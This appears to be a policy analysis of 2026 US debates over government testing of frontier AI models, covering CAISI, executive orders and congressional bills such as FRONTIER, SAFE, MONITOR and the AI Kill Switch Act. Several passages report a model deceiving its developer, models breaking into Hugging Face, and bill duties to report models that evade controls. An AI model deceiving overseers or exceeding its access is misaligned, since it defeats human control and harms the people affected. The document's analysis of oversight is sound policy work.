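Part of the reason is legal. NIST had signed the agreements with the companies directly, so ending them would have required a separate decision. Congress had also assigned NIST work on AI risk before the 2023 order, so its staff didn't need that order to study the subject. Under the January 23 order, earlier work was judged by whether it conflicted with goals that included national security, and tests for hacking and weapons abilities easily fit those goals.

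The office was also useful to people who might otherwise have opposed it. It cost little, gave officials information they couldn't get elsewhere, and gave companies free expert testing. *Persistent unilateral action*, a mathematical model of presidential policymaking, suggests that a president's action can last if it strengthens a group that benefits from it, because that group can then soften opposition to the policy. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, though the model can't show whether their support saved the office.

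Lowande and Poznansky offer a different explanation, that a new president gains less from revoking an order whose results are hard to reverse. They found that presidents revoked 30% of ordinary orders, but only 21% of those that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff. By 2025 the testing office had trained staff, working tests and a relationship with two leading developers, while the reporting duty had left nothing comparable. A new president could use or discard what the office had built, but couldn't quickly rebuild it.

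However, the office survived with a different purpose. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. CAISI's new name and renegotiated agreements fit that shift. Someone who supported the original institute because it might detect deceptive models could reasonably feel that the policy had ended.

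If one president can redirect an office, the next can too. The office's work can also decline without any formal decision. A revocation appears in the Federal Register, but no one has to publish a notice when specialists on loan return to their agencies. In 2026, CAISI lost a director after about three months, while every order and agreement that supported it stayed in place. Congress can also weaken such an office by denying it money for salaries and expenses, as it has done before to an office that a president created by executive order.

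### Planning around a rule that may not last

Companies that are willing to comply with a rule may still not prepare for it if they doubt it will last. Suppose Northfield could build a secure site where government testers examine its models. The site would cost $45 million and save $10 million a year for as long as the June order's review exists. Between June 2026 and January 2029 it would save about $26 million, so it would pay for itself only if the review continued under the next president.

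If Northfield puts the chance of revocation at the start of the next term at 15.5%, the expected saving over those four years is about 34, and the total of 60 justifies the site. If it puts the chance at 64%, as in 2025, the expected saving is about 14, and the total of 40 does not justify it. Northfield's decision changes even though the order's text and the cost of the site stay the same.

Government testers face a similar choice. It takes time to recruit a specialist, get them a security clearance and build a classified test that models can't easily beat. A researcher who could earn much more at an AI company may hesitate to join an office whose name and purpose keep changing. Managers who expect their office to be short-lived will tend to borrow staff and buy ready-made tests, which makes the office easier to close.

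Changes like these also make release dates hard to plan. In the two weeks from May 19, Northfield would have prepared for a 90-day review, then none, then one of up to 30 days. At 2 per day of delay, as in the earlier example, its expected cost would have gone from 180 to zero to 60. The final figure is 120 less than the first, but Northfield might already have moved a launch or promised customers a later date.

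Companies also have to consider what happens to the information they have already shared if a president cancels the review, because officials will still know what they learned about a model's weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues advise developers to get legal and technical assurances, before sharing a model, that the government will protect their information. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, gives companies no enforceable rights, so Northfield would do better to put those protections in a signed contract, which could outlast the order.

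Frazier and Rozenshtein expect that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may put off using new models if they can't tell whether anyone has checked them properly. By late June 2026, after the export controls and the request to limit GPT-5.6, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Many of those companies had bet heavily on President Trump's original hands-off approach.

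## The argument for putting testing under Congress, and the objections

After a few phone calls stopped the May draft of the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein looked to Congress for stability. Others have reached the same conclusion by different routes, often with different laws in mind. The full argument has five premises:

1. Testing has to reach developers who would rather refuse it.
2. Only a statute can lawfully compel all of them.
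3. The rules have to outlast one presidency.
4. Power over releases needs public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.
5. Congress can write rules that keep pace with the technology.

Few advocates need all five premises, because different premises support different laws. Someone who rejects one can usually still accept part of the conclusion.

### Three things a statute could do

Congress could codify CAISI by writing the office and its duties into a statute and funding it, but companies could still decline its tests. Congress could also make testing compulsory, so that a developer above some threshold has to submit its model before release but may launch it whatever the testers find. Or it could let officials block a release. Licensing is the strictest version, since every covered model has to wait for approval. In a milder version, companies can launch unless officials object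 to a particular model.

Suppose Northfield's model can disable a water system, and a test would reveal this on day 35. If Congress had only codified CAISI, Northfield might never agree to the test. If testing were compulsory, the government would learn of the problem, but Northfield could still launch on day 60 unless officials had the power to block the release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these steps more clearly than most proposals. The company published it on June 2, the day President Trump signed the June order and, according to Khan (2026), the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI proposes that Congress first make CAISI permanent and fund it. The director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official, and CAISI could hire quickly at competitive pay and use classified computers. Once CAISI had enough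 expertise and capacity, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them to the public. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a launch. Developers would have to publish what it found and how they responded.

The fragility of executive orders supports only codifying and funding CAISI. If Congress copied the June order's voluntary review into a statute, a new president could no longer cancel it on their first day in office, and Northfield could build its secure testing site with more confidence. But Northfield could still refuse to ask for a test on day 0. The case for compulsory testing also depends on the claim that voluntary participation leaves dangerous gaps. The case for blocking releases further assumes that developers will sometimes release models they shouldn't, even after seeing the test results.

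It is reasonable to stop at codifying and funding. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for avoiding overregulation in the short term while the government builds its capacity. A larger CAISI would fit this strategy because it would help officials decide later whether they need stronger rules.

However, writing CAISI into law would give it only limited protection. The statute would mainly prevent a president from closing the office or dropping its listed duties without going back to Congress. Congress would still decide on funding every year, and a permanent office with $11 million could be too small for its work. A president would also keep considerable influence over who runs CAISI and which dangers it looks for first.

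### Do companies already cooperate enough?

The simplest objection to compulsory testing is that the leading companies already volunteer. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) points to the companies' existing agreements with CAISI. Drawing on a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, Loesel suggests an arrangement that would need no new law, in which companies share a model with CAISI a few weeks before release if it has materially new capabilities.

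Cooperation also has advantages that a law could damage. Companies have given CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed. A company compelled to test might hand over only what the statute listed and have its lawyers answer the testers' questions. And none of the best-documented disputes of 2026 began with a developer refusing a government test.

Dario Amodei replies that most companies behaving well is not enough, because it takes only "the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as he wrote in November (quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This argument is persuasive for hacking and biological weapons, where one dangerous model can do great harm however carefully other companies test theirs. If five developers decide independently, and each is 95% likely to submit its next model for testing, there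 is still about a 23% chance that at least one will not.

Amodei has a commercial interest in his proposal, since Anthropic already bears the cost of testing and a law would impose that cost on its rivals too. That's a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

Companies' willingness to cooperate may also change. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments would not be enough as AI speeds up AI development. A company that expects a new model to accelerate its own research has more to lose from a month's delay than one that expects the model only to sell more subscriptions.

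If companies do cooperate reliably, compulsory testing loses its main justification. The argument for codifying CAISI still holds, because even a successful voluntary programme needs staff and money. So does the argument for public rules on blocking, since Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers when the Commerce Department restricted its models.

### How far can a president go without a new law?

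In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off all users' access to two models with a single letter. The government is also a large customer and can refuse to buy untested models. Because the government already has these powers, it is fair to ask why Congress needs to pass a testing law.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the June letter plausible but the facts unclear. Even if that authority holds up, power over one company's foreign users is much narrower than power to test every model. Export controls and purchasing rules both leave gaps, and a president who tried to fill them by executive order alone would probably lose in court.

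Export controls also hurt companies other than the AI developer. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government over the June restrictions, saying they did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Legion had no say in Anthropic's safeguards. A testing statute could penalize the developer for refusing instead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes civil penalties that are tied to a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

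The objection is more convincing as a prediction about companies than as a claim about law. Nearly all the leading American developers want foreign customers, and many want government contracts. A determined president might get most of the tests just by reminding them of this. But companies would then be complying because they feared powers that Congress created for other purposes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, but can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

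Only a statute can lawfully compel every developer within American jurisdiction, but Congress can't make a Chinese company submit a model before posting it on a Chinese website. It could restrict American businesses that offer the model, though people could still find copies elsewhere.

If presidents' existing powers turned out to be enough to compel testing, Congress wouldn't have to create a new duty to test. But it would have more reason to control how presidents use those powers, because they would be larger than most lawyers think. It would also still have reason to codify CAISI, since a president could stop asking for tests.

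### The TikTok law and statutes that presidents ignore

A statute lasts until Congress changes it, but a president can decline to enforce it. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 19, 2025. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok after that date could face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

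On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause four times that year. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. The attorney general also wrote to companies, including Apple and Google, saying they had broken no law and that the Justice Department was giving up its claims against them. Investors completed a deal for the American business in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

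The TikTok law shows that a statute depends on the president to enforce it. The law had bipartisan support, a fixed deadline and large penalties, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, but the president still declined to enforce it. A president who disliked compulsory testing could similarly tell the Justice Department not to fine Northfield.

Still, an unenforced statute differs from a revoked order because a later government might try to collect the penalties. That risk led Apple and Google to keep TikTok out of their American app stores for almost four weeks, until the attorney general reassured them in writing. In the earlier example, testing cost Northfield 60 and brought benefits of 20, for a net cost of 40. Suppose the penalty for skipping a test is 500 and the current president will never collect it. If Northfield sees a 10% chance that a later administration will, the expected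 penalty is 50, which is more than the net cost of 40, so it takes the test. A letter giving up the government's claims would lower that chance, though it's uncertain whether such a letter binds the next attorney general.

Congress can also make a law harder to ignore. Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, but a testing statute could let state attorneys general sue as well. It could also require companies to publish the main findings of each test, as OpenAI proposes. Customers and journalists could then see that a report was missing, even if federal officials did nothing. Neither measure would guarantee compliance, but a president who wanted to set the law aside would have to do more than tell one department not to enforce it.

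Some people might object to making AI policy durable, and say that each president should be free to set it because the technology changes every few months. If they are right, the argument for writing CAISI into law is much weaker. Compulsory testing would still need a statute, but Congress could write one that expires after four years.

### Who controls the power to block

The demand for public criteria has the widest political support. Anthropic said in June that any process for blocking a model should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Tech Policy Press. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product that can create expressive content. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article, describes enormous power with no coherent legal framework for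 when to use it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes further and says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. The public evidence supports a narrower claim, because the only documented cases are the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress could give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override it. These safeguards would apply whichever law the president used. Otherwise, officials could avoid the new procedure by sending another export-control letter.

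Under such a law, a named official might tell Northfield in writing on day 35 which danger the testers found and which published criterion the model fails, with the sensitive details in a classified annex. The company would have ten days to respond. Any ban would expire after 60 days unless the official renewed it with fresh reasons, and a judge could review both the ban and any renewal. Southmere, its rival with the same test results, would face the same criterion, and Northfield's lawyers could ask why officials had let Southmere launch.

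But Congress may hand most of this discretion back to the president. Amodei would let the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", and an official appointed by the president would probably decide what is unacceptable. The Export Control Reform Act shows how badly this can go. Congress wrote that law in broad terms and exempted it from most court review, which allowed the Commerce Department to act against Anthropic by letter in the most disputed federal action of the year.

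Loesel makes a similar objection, comparing the proposal to China's rules. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services, and regulators later withheld approval until satisfied with a model's ideology. Loesel fears that an American official who starts by asking about guardrails against hacking could end up asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. David Sacks objected to the May draft on similar grounds.

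American courts and the First Amendment make the Chinese outcome much less likely, but courts may rule too late to help a company whose launch has already been delayed. A better reply is that presidents already have some power to stop a release, and they keep it if Congress does nothing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote him describing the alternative to a formal review as "opaque and essentially lawless". A narrow statute could therefore protect companies better than no statute, but a vague one could leave them worse off, because they could no longer argue that officials lacked authority.

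The demand for fair procedure applies only if the government has a blocking power, so it also doesn't show that the government should have one. The case for blocking depends on a separate claim, that a developer shouldn't have the final say over a sufficiently dangerous model. Amodei accepts that claim, while OpenAI's June proposal leaves the decision with developers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to leaving it with them, though a company without another strong model on sale might have released it.

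If Congress can't write effective limits on the power to block models, it would be wiser to require testing without granting that power, because an official who can test a model but not block it has much less leverage over its developer.

### Can Congress keep up?

Amodei himself has doubts about the speed of legislation. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as his company's proposal, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned. By early December it still hadn't passed a law requiring tests, while developers had released several new generations of models.

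Congress could also write the wrong tests into law if it moved too quickly. A law modelled on the June order would require tests for hacking but miss the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Numbers in a statute also go out of date. Anthropic would apply its proposed rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass the first threshold. The financial thresholds spare small companies, but they would also exempt one that built a dangerous model.

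Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, doubts that any test before release can do enough. In a comment quoted by Encode, he said government approval would create "a false sense of security" because a laboratory can't reproduce all the ways people will use a general-purpose technology. He is right about this limit, and it is a good reason to monitor models after release and not to treat a pass as a certificate of safety. But it isn't a reason for officials to give up testing for the dangers that a laboratory can reveal.

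Another objection is that mandatory testing would favor the large companies that already lead the market. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's support for compulsory reviews probably reflects business interests as well as real safety concerns, since well-funded companies can more easily afford them. Cheaper Chinese open models might face severe restrictions or disappear from the American market. Just Security argues that making the order's process mandatory would lock in the leading firms' advantages.

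Leaving the process voluntary doesn't solve this. Just Security also points out that large companies may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout warns that the voluntary review could become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents. A small developer would probably do better under published rules with a high threshold than under secret rules that its larger rivals have read. Lehane says the requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

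The usual way to keep a testing law up to date is for Congress to require testing and let an agency choose and update the tests. But the more Congress leaves to the agency, the more power it gives to the president's appointees. Putting more detail in the statute would limit their discretion, but the statute would go out of date sooner.

Congress can ease this conflict by letting CAISI choose the tests, which need to change often, and writing the consequences into law. The grounds for blocking a model, the length of a ban and the right to appeal can stay the same for years. An official could then add a new test for deception without asking Congress, but couldn't invent a new reason to keep Northfield off the market.

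According to SmarterX, Ball proposes that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, which would avoid the need to write tests for individual models. Companies could update their frameworks as quickly as their models. But an auditor can only hold a company to what it has promised, and when SaferAI scored twelve such frameworks, the best reached 34%. Congress would need to set a minimum standard for the frameworks, which would bring back some of the problem Ball was trying to avoid.

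A slow agency could cause as much trouble as a slow Congress, so OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also make the testing requirement depend on CAISI's capacity. If six models arrived at once and CAISI could test only two in time, the other four could legally launch without a completed test. Compulsory testing therefore needs a properly funded CAISI, which is a good reason to fund it first.

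Frazier and Rozenshtein argue against waiting, saying that the real choice is between careful regulation now and "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. They assume that a serious incident is coming, which is likely but not certain. People who doubt that Congress can regulate AI well could still accept a law that gives CAISI money and a broad purpose, because it would have few technical details to get wrong. The law might also include a simple duty to submit models, with CAISI choosing the tests.

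### Who wants what from Congress

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the administration publicly describes the June framework as voluntary, but a heading in the paper calls it "not-so 'voluntary'". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) sees a contradiction in the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing but sets up much of what a licensing system would need. In comments reproduced in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, Chilson praised the order's rejection of licensing and its shorter review, but said that significant ambiguities remained.

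Amodei (2026) makes the most demanding proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, sets out five principles for legislation but rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and other national security risks. Officials could block internal training and use as well as public releases. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, describes the combined effect as close to a license to train. The proposal would cover dangers that arise before release, which the June order misses, but it would also give officials far more power that they could misuse. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

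| Who | Compulsory testing | A power to block releases |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Reportedly objected even to a voluntary review | Feared that the review would turn into licensing |
| James Madison Institute (Loesel) | No; voluntary tests by CAISI are enough | No; it would become a political tool |
| White House | No; the June framework is voluntary | Disclaims licensing, but restricted two models through export controls |
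| Neil Chilson | Welcomed the order's rejection of a mandatory regime | No; approval would give false security |
| Dean Ball | Prefers certified audits of companies | Criticises the approval of individual models |
| Frazier and Rozenshtein | Regard voluntary testing as the minimum | Warn of overreach if officials improvise after an attack |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | No |
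| Center for American Progress | Wants clear requirements for frontier models | Yes, temporarily, with court review |
| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, including over internal training and use |

OpenAI has emphasized different things at different times. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On November 30, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. The November call doesn't withdraw the June proposal, but a member of Congress could reasonably ask which of these ideas OpenAI would lobby for.

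The public seems to favour rules for AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is weaker evidence than support for a particular test would be, because the question didn't mention compulsory testing or a power to block. Gallup also asked it a year before Mythos.

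Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a testing law will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, saying that Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might work with Democrats. Londoño (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto threat is useful because it could push Congress toward a lighter law.

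A bill to codify and fund CAISI probably has the best chance of getting the president's signature. The administration has already asked Congress to more than double the office's budget, and a law that left testing voluntary would not contradict the June order. The president would be much less likely to sign a bill that made testing compulsory, since he hesitated to sign even a voluntary review.

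## What existing and proposed laws require

The bill that requires the least of AI companies has probably made the most progress in Congress. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year for the office from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than the $28.0 million the administration requested for 2027, and the authorisation would only permit the spending, not provide the money.

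The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. Under the text from the House Science Committee (2026), the Commerce Department would have three months to appoint a director, and testing would stay voluntary.

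### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have worked on a broader law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Their June discussion draft would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of the draft.

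In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
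| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed verifier assess the company continuously |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier holds roughly five companies. If Northfield had earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI, it would fall in the middle tier. An auditor would check each year whether it had followed its own framework, but no licensed verifier would judge whether its precautions were good enough, even though its model could disable a water system.

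The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let officials raise its computing thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train capable models with less computing, some dangerous ones would therefore fall outside the law.

The definitions changed too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June draft, unlike state laws, did not require the deaths or damage to come from a "single incident". The July bill does, and sets the damage threshold at $1 billion. A model that helped criminals carry out a thousand attacks costing $2 million each could have counted as a catastrophic risk under the June draft, but probably would not under the July bill. But the July bill also added a duty to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

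The July version also replaced the request to a court with an emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

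In the June dispute over Fable 5, these rules would have changed the procedure more than the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have acted within hours if the danger seemed imminent, and a provisional order could have covered the 18 days his controls lasted. But he would have had to explain in writing how the model threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could then use an export-control letter only if they gave a different reason, as Lutnick arguably did when he cited foreign military intelligence.

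Trahan has since revised the bill again, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the newest version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and describes it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Two stricter bills and a kill switch

The other two appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

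SAFE would also let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI over the summer's break-in.

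A day later, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system for advanced models. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas and that a law should require every company to accept them.

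Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

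A shutdown order works only if someone notices the danger. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a kill switch would have gone unused during that time.

The table compares the proposals. The FRONTIER column follows the July text except where it mentions the revision, and a dash means a detail is missing.

| | CAISI bill | June draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
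|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, if the company agrees | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators | Mainly about shutdown, not testing |
| When | By agreement | Continuously, with reports twice a year | Continuously; no government test before release | Before release | Before internal use or release | – |
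| Does internal use count? | Only by agreement | – | Yes, for risk reports and emergency orders | – | Yes | – |
| Who can block a model | Nobody under this bill | A court, if an attorney general asks | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | The regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security, in an emergency |
| Appeal | Not needed | The court hears the case first | Fast hearing, then federal courts | – | Sponsors promise due process | – |
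| Penalties | None for refusing a test | – | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | – | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm | – |
| State laws | Not its subject | Overrides many for three years | July: overrides state rules on similar duties; revised: keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | – |
| Start | Director within three months | – | Rules within 180 days; frameworks and audits after a year | – | Most duties after 18 months; emergency power almost at once | – |

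Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed her own framework. In July 2024, when she chaired the committee, it approved a bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law, but the full Senate never passed it.

### Government testers or private verifiers

Good tests for many catastrophic risks don't exist yet, so supporters of private verifiers want several licensed organisations to try different methods. The government would set the goal without having to know the best way to reach it. The Washington Examiner article gives the lack of good tests as the reason not to rely on a larger CAISI alone. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* adds that verifiers would compete on price and reputation, and that no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent.

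But a developer might also avoid a verifier known for being strict. Under the July bill, each of the largest companies would choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

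Those protections are sensible, but it would take time to show that they work, and the licensed verifiers don't exist yet. With only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market, as Khan argues. Government staff can also use classified attack methods more easily. CAISI already works with five companies, so SAFE would build on an arrangement that works at a small scale.

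Government testers are more exposed to political pressure than private verifiers, since the same administration can promote them, move them or cut their budget. Private verifiers could still face some pressure, because a government official would license them. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that in the July FRONTIER Act this official is a new under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints without Senate confirmation. The post adds that the bill never mentions CAISI, although the June draft would have formally established it, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

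The Foundation for American Innovation wants private verifiers to assess companies and a strong government office to measure models. This seems the better long-term arrangement, but for the first year or two, CAISI is the only candidate with a working relationship with all five companies.

### Standards or disclosure

Under a disclosure law, a company publishes its own safety rules and then has to follow them. Northfield, for example, might promise not to release a model that can shut down a regional power grid, but say nothing about water systems. If its model could disable a water system, the company could still release it without breaking that promise. A law with safety standards would let officials decide that the standards cover water systems too.

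In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, not by companies. The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. Of the three main bills, SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests.

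The July FRONTIER Act falls between requiring disclosure and setting standards. The regulator would set minimum requirements for what a company's framework covers, and verifiers would apply a general test to the largest companies: whether the expected benefits of a company's model outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after its precautions. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it is hard to use as a rule. A developer could claim that its model will speed up medical research so much that almost any risk is worth taking, and a verifier would have few numbers to dispute that claim.

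Standards are hard to write for dangers that nobody can measure well. A regulator can fairly easily require that a model fail to build a working attack on a certain simulated network, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will deceive its developer next year. CAISI would have to begin with the dangers it can measure, and companies would still have to judge the others themselves for some time.

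### Approval first or a power to halt

MONITOR and FRONTIER differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Northfield would have to wait under MONITOR but could launch under FRONTIER. A shortage of government staff would therefore delay launches under MONITOR and allow unexamined models to launch under FRONTIER.

Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would formalise what the Trump administration already does, as with GPT-5.6. A formal system could help companies, because courts can review a written refusal more easily than a phone call. But it would delay every covered model, including those that turn out to be harmless.

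A power to halt models has little effect on harmless ones, but officials might not be able to use it in time. FRONTIER's emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials might not have evidence of one until after an attack. The bill provides one early source of evidence by requiring a verifier who finds such a risk to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Northfield, in the middle tier, would have no verifier to make that referral.

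SAFE would make testing compulsory and give officials the power to block a release. They would see every covered model before its release and could concentrate on the few that seemed dangerous. If Congress could fund enough evaluators, SAFE would deal with both problems better than either of the other bills.

### The 18-month wait

Most of SAFE would not apply until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, the tests would become compulsory in September 2028, about four months before the next president took office. Neil Chilson counted six models released in three months in early 2026. At that pace, developers would release 36 models in those 18 months.

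Some delay is reasonable because SAFE would require a small office to write standards, hire evaluators and place them inside several of the world's richest companies. A rule that came into force before the evaluators were in place would either block every launch or have no effect. FRONTIER's deadlines are not much shorter, since large companies would have a year to produce their first framework and audit.

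But some duties need less preparation than others. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, and the law could almost immediately require the five that already work with CAISI to continue. Only the new standards, and perhaps the placement of permanent evaluators, need most of the 18 months. The draft's early emergency power partly covers this period, but until the duties take effect, the secretary would have to decide when to use it based on evidence that companies chose to share.

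### Weaknesses the bills would leave

Only SAFE and MONITOR would deal with a developer that refuses a pre-release test. FRONTIER would make the largest companies admit a verifier but leave pre-release government testing to the voluntary agreements. The CAISI bill and the Kill Switch Act would not require any company to accept a test.

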